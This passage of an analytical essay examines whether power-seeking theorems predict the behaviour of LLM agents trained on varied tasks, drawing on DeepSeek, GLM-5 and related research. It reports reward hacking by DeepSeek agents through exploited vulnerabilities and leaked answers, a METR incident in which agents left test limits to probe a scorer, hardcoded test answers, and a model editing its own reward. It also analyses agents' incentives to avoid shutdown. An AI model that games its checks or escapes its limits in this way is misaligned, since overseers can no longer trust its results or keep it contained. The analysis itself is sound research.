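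Even an exact list of training tasks wouldn't give their distribution, which also depends on how often the training program draws each task. DeepSeek's table doesn't show these frequencies. GLM-5's developers used software that changes the proportions of tasks during training, and their description of the software doesn't give those proportions.

A task's influence also depends on how well the agent does at it. In DeepSeek's method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, these differences are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. For a pass-or-fail task with success rate s, the average size of the differences in a large group of attempts is about 2s(1 − s), which is about 25 times as large for a task the agent solves half the time as for one it solves once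 in a hundred attempts. The tasks with the most influence therefore change as the agent improves.

### The prompt usually states the task

In an example from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The price of the second night's hotel determines how much the user can spend on meals and sightseeing that day. The prompt states all these conditions and the format of the answer. The agent uses its tools to look up hotels and restaurants, then calls submit_result, and a short program checks the itinerary.

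Like the delivery robot that knows its task before the fork, this agent has no reason to prepare for a different trip, because nobody will ask it for one. Keeping options open may still be the best way to plan this trip, but the other 85,000 tasks don't make doing so more useful.

Developers also try to remove uncertainty about what the task is. GLM-5's developers add requirements to software task descriptions so that a solution that follows the description will fit the tests. In DeepSeek's newer process, one AI agent looks for mismatches between the description and what the tests check, and another repairs them. If a requirement is unstated, good work can fail the tests for reasons the agent couldn't have known, so developers have a practical reason to avoid the uncertainty that would make POWER relevant.

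Conversations are an exception. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek builds both single-request and multi-turn environments, using patterns from real work. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and later asks for an old version of one of the files. An agent that deleted the old versions can't provide it. If the reward covers the whole conversation, the agent has a reason to keep them before it knows which file the user will want. This is a small version of the delayed game of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, with the disclosure coming in the user's second message.

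However, a task taken from a conversation may not work this way. For some coding tasks, DeepSeek starts the agent at one turn in a recorded session. An agent that starts at the fifth turn works from the state the first four turns produced. If its episode ends with that task, it gets no reward for what it leaves for the sixth turn.

An agent with a hidden grader is also uncertain about its task, but if it never sees the tests, it resembles the robot that never learns its task. It should choose whatever scores best on average across all the tests that would fit the request. Suppose a quick repair would pass 70% of those tests, while a thorough repair would pass 95% but lose 0.1 for the extra time. The thorough repair averages 0.85 against 0.70, so the agent should always choose it. Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to keep its options open only if it can run some of the tests partway through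 the work, and so learn part of its task late.

An agent can also know its task but be uncertain about the world. Suppose the robot has a parcel for an engineer and finds out only in the hall whether she is in the workshop or the laboratory. The hall's second door is useful even though there is only one task. Web search has the same structure, since the agent knows the question but not which page has the answer. Keeping several leads open can therefore be the best policy in every search task, and even training on only one kind of question would reward it.

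### Each attempt usually starts afresh

The training program usually starts each attempt from a prepared copy of the environment, so the agent can't use anything it acquired in an earlier task. DeepSeek and GLM-5's developers train by comparing several attempts at one task, and the comparison is fair only if every attempt starts from the same state. If the first attempt could leave a finished solution for the second, the second attempt's success would be little evidence of how good its own actions were.

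Reports sometimes call state persistent in a narrower sense, meaning that it is saved so a single attempt at a task can resume. DeepSeek's newer system can suspend a long attempt, save everything in the sandbox and resume later, which frees processors for other work. *Kimi K3* (2026) lists "persistent rollout and sandbox states" among the model's training infrastructure, where a rollout is one attempt at a task. Saving state this way doesn't by itself carry anything over to the next task.

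The environment descriptions in *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *GLM-5* mention no files or memory that carry over between tasks, though the developers may have used some. Developers may also train other agents with notebooks or project folders that last for weeks. Such an agent could benefit from tools, access rights or information it collected earlier.

Even if resources persist between tasks, training gives the agent a reason to collect them only if the later task's reward counts towards the return assigned to the earlier action. Suppose an agent can give up 0.05 of reward in one task to get a resource that provides two options instead of one in the next. If each option's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the extra option raises the expected reward by 1/6. If the return covers both tasks and the resource survives in a share m of cases, getting it raises the expected return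 when m/6 is more than 0.05, or m is above 30%. If the program scores the tasks separately, getting the resource only lowers the first task's score, whatever m is.

The network's parameters do carry over between tasks. If searching a disk for passwords helps with one task, training can make the agent more likely to search for them in the next, even though it has kept none of the passwords. But training has rewarded the agent only for searches that helped within a single task, not for building up a stock of passwords across tasks.

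Resets also limit the horizon. The results for γ = 1 describe an endless future, while a training episode must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. DeepSeek-V3.2 could handle about 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and GLM-5's training included examples of up to 202,752. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 both went up to a million tokens, and DeepSeek found that the longer limit improved results on very long tasks.

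Within an episode, an agent can be entirely far-sighted. GLM-5's formula for agent training applies one score to a whole attempt and doesn't discount it for delay, so an early action counts as much as a late one. In effect, γ is 1 until the episode ends and 0 afterwards. Longer contexts therefore give the agent more time for preparation to improve its score, but still no reason to prepare for anything beyond the current episode.

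### Most tasks come with their own environment

The theorems vary the reward within one fixed environment, but in agent training the environment changes too. DeepSeek's 4,417 general tasks use 1,827 synthetic environments, an average of 2.4 tasks per environment. In each of its software tasks, the agent works on a particular problem in a particular version of a program.

This affects POWER because POWER averages over tasks within one environment. Suppose the delivery company has 10,000 buildings, each with its own single kind of delivery. The average for each building then contains one reward function, and a room's POWER is how well the robot can do at that delivery from there. Doors to other rooms add nothing unless they help with that delivery. The 10,000 tasks are extremely varied as a collection, but no state serves more than one of them.

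One could treat all the buildings as a single large environment in which the robot starts at a random place. This is mathematically valid, but the robot still can't walk from one building to another, so its POWER doesn't include anything it could have done in the others. Permuting the rewards doesn't help either, because it can move the reward for a delivery into a building that the robot can never enter.

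The environment for a single task may also change during training, whereas the theorems need the probabilities of events to stay the same. For example, DeepSeek's search agents use live web search. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on an agent that carries out long web investigations, changing environments keep shifting the training data and make learning less stable.

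The environments do share tools. An agent can use a command line, read files and save backups in almost any software project. DeepSeek deliberately trains across several scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools), which could strengthen habits that work in all of them. That would fit Ngo and colleagues' argument about behaviour that correlates with reward.

### Rewards for features of the result

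A checking program rewards only a few features of the final state, such as whether the tests pass or the answer is correct, rather than assigning an independent reward to every possible arrangement of files on a disk. Permuting rewards among states therefore produces mostly tasks that nobody would set. The permutation argument can still work if we permute the weights of the features instead, but it may give a different result.

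Suppose the left door in the corridor leads to ten storage bays, while the hall on the right still leads to a workshop and a laboratory. The robot can stay in any of the twelve places, and it is far-sighted enough to ignore travel time.

- If all twelve places have different rewards, turning left is best in ten of every twelve arrangements.
- If the reward depends only on the kind of room, there are three numbers to arrange, and turning right is best in two thirds of the arrangements.
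- If the reward depends only on the side of the building, there are two numbers, and each turn is best in half.

Features can therefore strengthen the tendency, remove it or reverse it. Applying the theorem to the tasks people actually set also requires that, whenever a realistic reward favours the smaller set of options, the swapped version that favours the larger set is realistic too.

This condition is plausible for some parts of agent training. DeepSeek's search questions have answers from a wide range of subjects, and for most questions about one obscure town, someone could write a similar question about another. The condition fails when the swap would exchange success and failure. DeepSeek accepts a software environment only if the reference solution makes at least one failing test pass and breaks no passing tests. All 24,667 software tasks therefore reward working code, and DeepSeek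 would reject a reversed task that rewarded the agent for leaving the bug in place.

The signs of the weights matter for the same reason. In a strategy game, for example, the reward might be a weighted sum of the minerals and gas that the agent holds at the end. If both weights are negative, the agent does best by throwing everything away. If either is positive, it should gather that resource. Swapping the weights doesn't change whether it gathers anything, so to predict this we only need to know which signs the designers would choose, and counting permutations doesn't help.

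Rewards can also depend on what the agent did along the way. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a penalty for long answers and a reward for keeping to one language. If a reward can depend on the agent's actions in any way, the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. Suppose a robot has two possible actions at each of ten steps, and one of the two at the first step switches it off. If we still count the actions it chooses after shutdown, even though they have no effect, 512 of the 1,024 possible action sequences start with shutdown. If each sequence has a different value, shutdown is best in half of the possible ways to assign those values to the sequences.

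If the reward depends only on what the robot observes, all 512 sequences that begin with shutdown look the same, while the others could produce 512 different records, so shutdown is best in one in 513 arrangements of the rewards. If the reward depends only on where the robot ends up, and it can finish in one of three rooms or switched off, the fraction is one in four. The strength of the tendency therefore depends on what the reward can be based on. Real training rewards depend mostly on the result, as in the last case, but developers choose them far too selectively for one in four to be a prediction.

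### Payment at submission

In most of these tasks, the agent earns its main reward only by finishing, and an attempt that stops before there is anything to check earns nothing. This gives a simple prediction about interruption that doesn't use permutations.

Suppose task i pays 1 if the submitted work passes and 0 otherwise, and let p_i be the best chance of passing that the agent still has. An interruption before submission lowers its expected reward from p_i to 0. If w_i is the share of episodes with task i, the average loss is

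w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The expected reward for finishing is positive for any mixture of tasks that the agent has some chance of completing. DeepSeek kept only those general tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, so the model had some expected reward to lose at the start of every one. Training on a single task would produce the same incentive to protect that reward. Because the reward for finishing is the same in every task, it acts through the average reward function and adds nothing to the premium for choosing between options.

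The score is fixed after submission, so switching the agent off then doesn't lower its score on any task, and the average loss is zero however varied the tasks are. An optimal agent in this kind of training has a reason to avoid interruption while it works, but no reason to keep running once it has finished.

A length penalty makes the first half of this prediction less absolute. Suppose each additional thousand tokens lowers the reward by 0.01, and the agent has a 30% chance of earning a reward of 1 for success. Continuing is worthwhile if it needs fewer than 30,000 more tokens. If it needs more than that, the agent would do better to stop, so an interruption would help it. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training, the prompt includes an effort level from 1 to 100, and the penalty falls exponentially as that level rises. If a higher level reduces the penalty to 0.0037 per thousand tokens, continuing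 is worthwhile up to about 81,000 more tokens. DeepSeek also caps the total penalty, so once an attempt reaches the cap, further tokens add no penalty.

The prediction depends even more on how the program scores interruptions. GLM-5's developers discard attempts that fail because the environment crashed, since such failures are weak evidence of the agent's ability. DeepSeek counts a crash that the agent caused as a failure. A program can use either rule with one task or with thousands. Suppose one method succeeds in 80% of the attempts that finish, but half of its attempts end in a crash that it caused. Another succeeds in 70% and never crashes. If crashes count as failures, the success rates are 40% and 70%, so the method that never crashes scores higher. If the program wrongly attributes the crashes to the environment and discards those attempts, the rates are 80% and 70%, so the method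 that causes crashes scores higher.

The agent also has to be able to affect whether an interruption happens. If a time limit ends an attempt whatever the agent does, the agent loses reward when it is stopped but can't learn to prevent the interruption.

These tasks also share a checking system, and access to it would help with nearly all of them. DeepSeek's developers write that they frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. Some agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or obtained leaked answers from servers that distribute software packages. The developers responded by restricting what each sandbox could do and which networks it could reach. This reward hacking is the clearest example in these reports of agents seeking access they weren't meant to have. It doesn't show that variety was the cause, since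 an agent trained on a single task with a checker it could exploit would have the same incentive.

The table compares the assumptions with usual practice.

| Assumption | Usual practice | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Each state has its own reward | A checker scores a few features of the result, often with a penalty for length | The tendency can become stronger or weaker, or change direction |
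| All permutations of a reward count equally | Developers reward success and reject the reverse | Counting permutations doesn't give the probability of avoiding interruption |
| All tasks share one environment | Many tasks have their own environment | POWER at a given state averages over very few tasks |
| The agent learns its task late | The prompt states the task | The agent has no reason to prepare for other tasks, except in some conversations |
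| What the agent gains lasts until it learns its task | Each attempt starts from a fresh copy | Gains from one task can't help with the next |
| The horizon is very long | The episode ends at submission or at a length limit | Options and continued operation have value only until then |

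## What the result predicts for policies trained short of the optimum

The predictions so far about forks and interruptions concern optimal policies, which training rarely produces. In an online exchange about the theorems, a critic told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The critic argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and compared an optimal policy in a small model to a cheat sheet, which gives the right answers without any skill. Turner replied that researchers do train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimum, and that a simplified model is a sensible place to start. He later added a note saying that he had been very wrong to disagree and that not listening was "a serious error". He still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses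 to plan, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that we shouldn't expect a trained agent to pursue its reward. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. The training program then strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising litter and picking it up. The robot may learn to put litter in bins wherever it finds it, but nothing in this process requires it to value the button. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make actions more or less likely according to the rewards that followed them and don't learn a separate model of the environment.

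The essay also explains why proofs of convergence are little help with real agents. Value iteration, a standard algorithm with such a proof, repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state using the values of neighbouring states, so a very large reward anywhere in the world will eventually affect the agent's current choice. In Turner's example, a drug on the other side of the world gives enormous reward, and after enough updates the agent sets off to get it. This works only because the algorithm covers every state and action, whereas a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

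Limited exploration can keep a policy far from the optimum. Suppose a valuable outcome requires eight particular actions in a row, and an untrained agent takes each of them with probability 1/10. The agent will succeed in about one episode in 100 million, so there is only about a 1% chance that a million episodes will include a success. If the outcome requires only four actions, a million episodes will include about 100 successes.

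Whether a policy values reward matters less for predicting its behavior during training. Whatever it pursues, if anything, a policy that gets nearly the maximum reward must make nearly the best choices wherever they substantially affect reward. Turner's original reply therefore works for small environments, where an algorithm can cover every state, but not for large neural networks, for which hardly any such proofs exist.

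He also made a more modest argument in the exchange. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if most goals are easier to achieve when the agent isn't shut down, an agent well short of optimal may still find something better than shutdown. This is plausible when the loss is obvious, but to predict subtler choices we need to know which options the agent can use.

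### Power that an imperfect agent can use

POWER gives odd results for limited agents. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, so POWER treats winning as something you can do. Turner and colleagues address this in an appendix. Their definition C.1 replaces the optimal policy with pol(R, γ), roughly the best policy the agent knows for the reward function R and discount factor γ. For γ below 1, it can be written as

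POWER^pol_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[ V^pol_R(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state the agent reaches from s, and V^pol_R is the value of continuing with the policy it knows. If that policy is always optimal, this is ordinary POWER. At γ = 1, the definition uses the limit as the discount factor in the value approaches 1.

Their example has a vast number of actions and five rooms in which the agent can stay forever. At the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to room 1 and half to room 2. On the right, one action leads to room 3, one to room 4, and all the others to room 5. An agent that explores at random will soon find rooms 1, 2 and 5, but is very unlikely to find rooms 3 and 4.

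The paper examines this agent at three stages of competence. At first it acts at random regardless of its task, so its POWER is the expected value of a single reward draw. Once it can reach three rooms, its POWER is the expected maximum of three draws, and once it knows the whole environment, it is the expected maximum of five. The table gives the values for independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1 at γ = 1.

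| What the agent can do | POWER at the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reach rooms 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Reach all five rooms | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

As the agent improves, the preferred branch changes from left to right, even though the environment and the mixture of tasks stay the same. If it learns its task just after the fork, it should always go left at the second stage and always go right at the third. If it knows its task from the start, it goes left in two thirds of tasks at the second stage and in two fifths at the third.

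An agent can also know about every option and still choose badly among them. At the earlier fork, the right branch costs 0.1 and leads to a choice between two outcomes, and the left branch leads to one. Suppose the agent learns the values after the fork and picks the better of the two right-hand outcomes with probability a, however close they are. The better outcome averages 2/3 and the worse one 1/3, so the right branch is worth

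1/3 + a/3 − 0.1.

This is more than the 0.5 available on the left only if a is above 0.8. An agent that chooses correctly three times in four does better by going left and avoiding the choice. Training that makes an agent more competent can therefore give it a reason to keep more options open, even if the training includes no new tasks.

### How much a small shortfall permits

A short derivation, not taken from any of the papers, gives a rough idea of how close to the optimum a policy must be before these predictions constrain it. Suppose its average return is within δ of the best possible, and the wrong branch at a fork costs at least Δ, however well the agent acts afterwards. If the policy takes the wrong branch with probability q, it loses at least qΔ on average. This can't be more than δ, so

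q ≤ δ/Δ.

At the fork with a penalty of 0.1, an agent that learns its task after the fork has an expected return of 0.567 if it goes right and 0.5 if it goes left, so the difference Δ is 0.067. If training gets within 0.02 of the best expected return, the policy goes left in at most 30% of episodes.

If the fork appears in only a share f of episodes, the bound becomes δ/(fΔ). When f is 1%, the bound is 3,000%, so it doesn't restrict the policy. Going left at every fork would then lower the average return by 0.00067, far less than the shortfall of 0.02. With these values of δ and Δ, the bound restricts the policy only if the fork appears in more than 30% of episodes.

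To use the bound, we also need to know the best possible return. A program can calculate this for a small maze. But if a software agent passes 80% of its tasks, the best possible rate might be 82% or 100%, so the shortfall might be 0.02 or 0.2. If it is 0.2, the bound gives no information about a choice worth 0.067, even if that choice comes up in every episode.

The constraint is looser still for an agent that knows its task before the fork, because the difference between the branches then varies from task to task and is often close to zero. At the optimum, this agent goes right, to the branch with more options, in 56.7% of tasks. A policy within 0.02 of the best could go right in as few as 37% or as many as 76%, if its mistakes all favored one branch and occurred in the tasks where they reduced performance least. A nearly optimal policy could therefore choose the branch with fewer options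 in most tasks.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves an exact relation for a single choice between two actions. Here δ is the shortfall as a fraction of the best success rate, and it equals the probability of the wrong action multiplied by the gap between the two success rates, as a fraction of the higher one. In a bet where one side wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, a shortfall of 2% means the agent picks the wrong side 3.5% of the time. If the odds are 51 to 49, the same shortfall means it picks the wrong side 51% of the time. High average performance is therefore strong evidence that the agent usually picks the better action when the success rates are far apart, but weak evidence when they are close.

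### Competence across many goals

A single fork may tell us little about a policy, but success at many goals can reveal a great deal about what it has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal made up of successive sub-goals. For every goal with at most n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that the policy of such an agent determines an approximate world model, meaning estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

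√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with probability 1/2 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.105 when n is 51 and at most 0.033 when n is 501.

The proof uses either-or goals. In Nayebi's version, an agent has to try a particular action n times, and it commits at the start to getting either at most k successes or more than k. Suppose the action succeeds 70% of the time and the agent will try it 100 times. A competent agent commits to "more than k" when k is 50 and to "at most k" when k is 90. Its choice switches when k is near 70, so an observer can estimate the probability without inspecting the network.

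This result supports part of the argument that general agents will seek power. A world model contains the information needed to work out how a resource could help with an unfamiliar task, and an agent that uses this information has more of the power that definition C.1 measures. However, Richens and colleagues show only that the policy encodes this information, and they say their theorem doesn't establish that the agent plans with it.

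The theorem on world models also assumes that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. In such an environment, all states have equal POWER at γ = 1, so a perfectly far-sighted agent can't permanently lose options. The theorem therefore doesn't cover locked doors or permanent shutdown, the cases where the power-seeking theorems are most informative.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities. A varied set of one-step tasks would not force it to learn how its environment works.

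The method can work even when agents aren't equally competent at every goal. The researchers trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more experience, the agents could handle goals with more sub-goals, and the recovered models became more accurate. Every agent still failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, yet the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Nayebi proves a version that requires only a low average shortfall over the test goals and allows policies that choose at random.

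General agents don't perform equally well on all tasks, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) ties its guarantees to individual transitions. For each transition, it constructs a set of at least n goals that test what the agent has learned about it. Forks need similar local tests, because an agent may do very well on average and still have learned almost nothing about a choice that rarely comes up.

### Working out the task from experience

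An agent that isn't told its task has to infer it from what it observes. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the frequency of each task as its probability, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return, taking into account what it could still learn. If training produces such an agent, the training task distribution has in effect become the agent's initial beliefs about its task.

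Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether training produces this behaviour. They trained agents with memory on distributions of prediction tasks and of bandit tasks, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved much like Bayes-optimal ones, and their internal computations were similar enough for one kind of agent to approximately simulate the other. Mikulik and colleagues also showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of the training process, so an agent that becomes Bayes-optimal has no tendency to change with more training. This doesn't guarantee that an agent with limited experience in a large environment will become Bayes-optimal.

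A simple bandit task shows how variety gives such an agent a reason to gather information. Lever A always pays 0.5. Lever B pays 1 on every pull in 40% of tasks and nothing in the rest. If the agent has only one pull, it should choose A. If it has ten, it can try B once and then stay with whichever lever is better, which earns an average of

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 × 0.5 = 6.7,

compared with 5 from pulling A every time. If B paid the same in every task, the agent would have nothing to find out.

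Bayes-optimal agents are also risk-neutral, since they consider only the average return. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changes the training procedure to produce agents that respond to risk, or that act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. At the fork, this would affect how much reward an agent gives up to keep its options open. The value of the better of two uniform outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.236, compared with 0.289 for a single outcome. An agent that subtracts half a standard deviation from each branch's average will go right even if doing so reduces its reward by up to 0.193, compared with 0.167 for a risk-neutral agent. Two training methods could therefore produce different amounts of option-seeking from the same tasks.

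### When the informative cases are rare

Training on a mixture can leave a policy with a mistaken habit if the cases that would expose the mistake are too rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how rare they have to be. In one of their environments, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the corner therefore usually earns as much reward as going to the cheese. The researchers varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and then tested the agents on such mazes.

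With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of mazes, the agents did not reliably follow the cheese until it was away from the corner in about 10% of the training mazes. In a second environment, a dish usually marked the position of the cheese, and separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough. Training for much longer helped only slightly in this second environment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a result similar to the bound for rare forks. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the share of informative cases is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, then some policy within that shortfall pursues the wrong goal whenever the two goals conflict. They prove only that such a policy exists, but the experiments show that training can produce one.

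Their third environment is more relevant to gathering resources, because it resembles the experiment with keys and boxes that Ngo and colleagues cite. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. Again, about a tenth of the training mazes had to be like the test mazes before ordinary training reliably kept the agent from collecting too many keys. The result supports the suggestion that variety can weaken a habit of collecting too much, but a few exceptions among thousands of similar tasks may not be enough.

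Developers can also change which cases the agent practises. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods in which a second program selects mazes where the agent appears to fall furthest short of the best possible return. When 1% of the underlying mazes had the cheese away from the corner, all the methods taught the agent to follow the cheese. They were less reliable in mazes with keys and chests. One did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return from the agent's past results, which gave poor estimates in mazes with few chests. Under these methods, the training task distribution depends partly on the agent's mistakes, so the original collection of tasks no longer reliably shows what shaped the policy.

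### Four predictions and a habit that resembles them

If training gets close enough to the optimum at the relevant forks, the argument about options leads to four predictions.

1. An agent that learns its task late will pay more for options when its tasks disagree more about which outcome is best. Suppose the rewards of two outcomes are normally distributed with equal means and a standard deviation of 0.3, and access to the second outcome costs 0.1. The agent should pay if the correlation between the rewards is below about 0.65. Above that, the two outcomes are too alike for the choice to be worth the price.
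2. The agent should stop paying for options that its task doesn't need once it knows what the task is. If it still gathers them, the reason must be something other than uncertainty about the task.
3. Preparation should pay for itself within the episodes used in training. If a tool takes three steps to fetch and saves one step each time the agent uses it, fetching it is worthwhile only when at least four uses remain. Training in shorter episodes gives the agent no reason to fetch it.
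4. The agent should favour means that it can use. Access to a database adds nothing to the return of an agent that can't write a query, however much an optimal policy could do with it.

An agent could also gather resources out of the kind of habit Ngo and colleagues describe, which forms because a resource has helped in nearly every task. The habit can form even if the agent always knew its task, and even if it trained on only one.

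Variety may still make a shared habit more prominent. *Reward is not the optimization target* notes that a broad curriculum could reinforce a general motive through many tasks, while each task reinforces its own specialised behaviour only in a narrow setting. Suppose an agent practises 1,000 tasks equally often over a million episodes. A behaviour specific to one task gets 1,000 episodes of practice, whereas one that helps in all of them gets a million. The behaviour that helps in every task might be pursuing resources, but it might also be checking one's work or reading instructions carefully.

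Training may do little to correct such a habit in tasks where it doesn't help. Suppose collecting a resource adds 0.2 to the return in 90% of tasks and subtracts 0.05 in the other 10%. A policy that always collects the resource averages only 0.005 less than the best policy, which skips it in that 10%.

The two explanations lead to different expectations when someone changes the training or the situation.

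| Change | If the agent is keeping options for an unknown task | If the agent has learned a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent its task earlier | It stops gathering what the task doesn't need | It may continue |
| Train on one task where the resource always helps | It has no uncertainty about the task to prepare for | The habit can still form |
| Make the tasks disagree more, with the resource's average benefit unchanged | It pays more for access to different outcomes | The effect depends on how often the resource helps |
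| Add many tasks where collecting is a waste | It collects less if the options lose value on average | The habit weakens if the tasks are common and costly enough |

Both explanations can be true of the same agent. For example, a software agent might save a backup because it can't yet tell which version the user will want, and also because saving backups has helped in most of its previous tasks. We can't tell from one saved backup how much each reason contributed.

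### Evidence from language-model agents

Incidents involving language-model agents are hard to interpret for the same reason. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on an incident in which agents went outside the limits of a test, apparently mainly to understand how the scorer worked. At the fork, an agent gains about 0.12 by learning its task before the choice rather than after, so an agent that doesn't know how its work will be scored has a reason to find out. But learning about scorers may also have helped in many earlier tasks, which could have made it a habit. The incident fits both explanations, and it doesn't show whether training on fewer kinds of task would have prevented it.

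Interest in a scorer also differs from a desire for reward itself. A coding agent that writes the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass. Turner distinguishes this from altering the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks designed to lead it towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is some evidence against a strong general tendency to seize control of reward, but the experiment didn't test whether the model gathered money, access or other means.

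Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments that agents were unlikely to pursue reward. He had reasoned that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training couldn't reinforce thoughts about it. But language models learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks the pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise by itself from ordinary reinforcement learning.

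### A test that separates variety from timing

An experiment to test whether variety makes an agent keep its options open would have to vary both the number of tasks and when the agent learns its task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues vary the mixture of mazes in their experiments, but not when the agent learns its task. Richens and colleagues vary how much experience the agent has, and give it the goal at the start.

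The fork with a penalty of 0.1 could serve as the environment. One group of agents would train on a single set of values for the three outcomes, and another on new values in every episode. Within each group, half the agents would see the values before the fork and half after it. The timing should make little difference to agents with fixed values, because they can learn the best branch from experience. The optimal share of right turns for agents with varied values is 56.7% if they see the values before the fork and 100% if they see them after it.

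This comparison would work only if the agents were close to optimal. With a shortfall of 0.02, agents that see the values first could go right in up to 76% of episodes, and agents that see them afterwards in as few as 70%, so the two ranges overlap. With a shortfall of 0.01, these limits are 71% and 85%. The ranges no longer overlap, so the results would show whether the disclosure time had the predicted effect.

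## Goals that training leaves undetermined

The experiment at the fork would test agents on choices like the ones they had practised. Agents in use also meet situations that never came up in training, where many different behaviours are consistent with the rewards they received. Another way to apply the theorems to trained agents therefore uses a distribution over the goals an agent might have learned, rather than over the tasks that developers gave it. This changes the effect that variety in training should have.

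### Decisions that a swap can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli treat a decision procedure as a function that takes an input, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of choosing an outcome from a given set. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single permutation turns every input that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. It is n-fold retargetable if n permutations do this, all of them produce inputs that the analysis allows, and no two of them ever produce the same input. In every orbit, meaning a set of inputs that are permutations of one another, at least n times as many inputs then favour B as favour A, so B is at least as likely as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the inputs.

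Many procedures meet this condition if B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. Examples include maximising expected utility, minimising it, choosing outcomes with a probability that rises exponentially with their utility, and taking the best of a few random draws. The result covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. A rule that always picks the same outcome, whatever its input, is not retargetable.

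The tendency can be weak even where the result applies. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, choosing between a plate with a cherry and a plate with an apple and a banana, accepts any fruit worth at least 3 and picks among the acceptable ones at random. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, the cherry is worth 0 in two of the six arrangements, and the agent then always chooses the second plate. In the other four, each plate has one acceptable fruit, so the agent is equally likely to choose either. The agent therefore favors the second plate in only a third of the arrangements, though it never favors the first.

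The result also depends on what the swap redirects. At the start of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. Under most reward functions, an agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will choose one of the other four, simply because there are more of them. It would do so even if all four killed it. In that case, an agent that chooses based on where it ends up would climb down under most reward functions, since staying alive leads to more outcomes.

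Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better training procedures are more retargetable. Suppose the reward depends on the screen after 1,000 steps. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room, because there are more combinations of rooms, items and points, so a perfect planner would leave under most reward functions. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to learn to leave the room, so changing the reward can't make it go elsewhere.

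Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, and the reward is a weighted sum of the items the player holds at the end. If the trained agent stays in the first room with its key, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights sends the agent out for the sword. The player can also finish with both items, so if both weights are positive, an agent that always found the best result would leave the room even without the swap. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for exploration, to be even more retargetable. They present the extension to advanced agents in the real world as speculation.

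### Goals that fit the training data

The count in the *Montezuma's Revenge* argument covers rewards that a developer could have chosen, so the objection that developers don't choose at random applies again. Krakovna and Kramar instead hold the training reward fixed and count the goals that training leaves open. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited in training.

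In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent trying to reach the coin and an agent trying to reach the end of the level would therefore take the same actions, so the training is compatible with either goal. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent trying to reach the end of the level runs past it.

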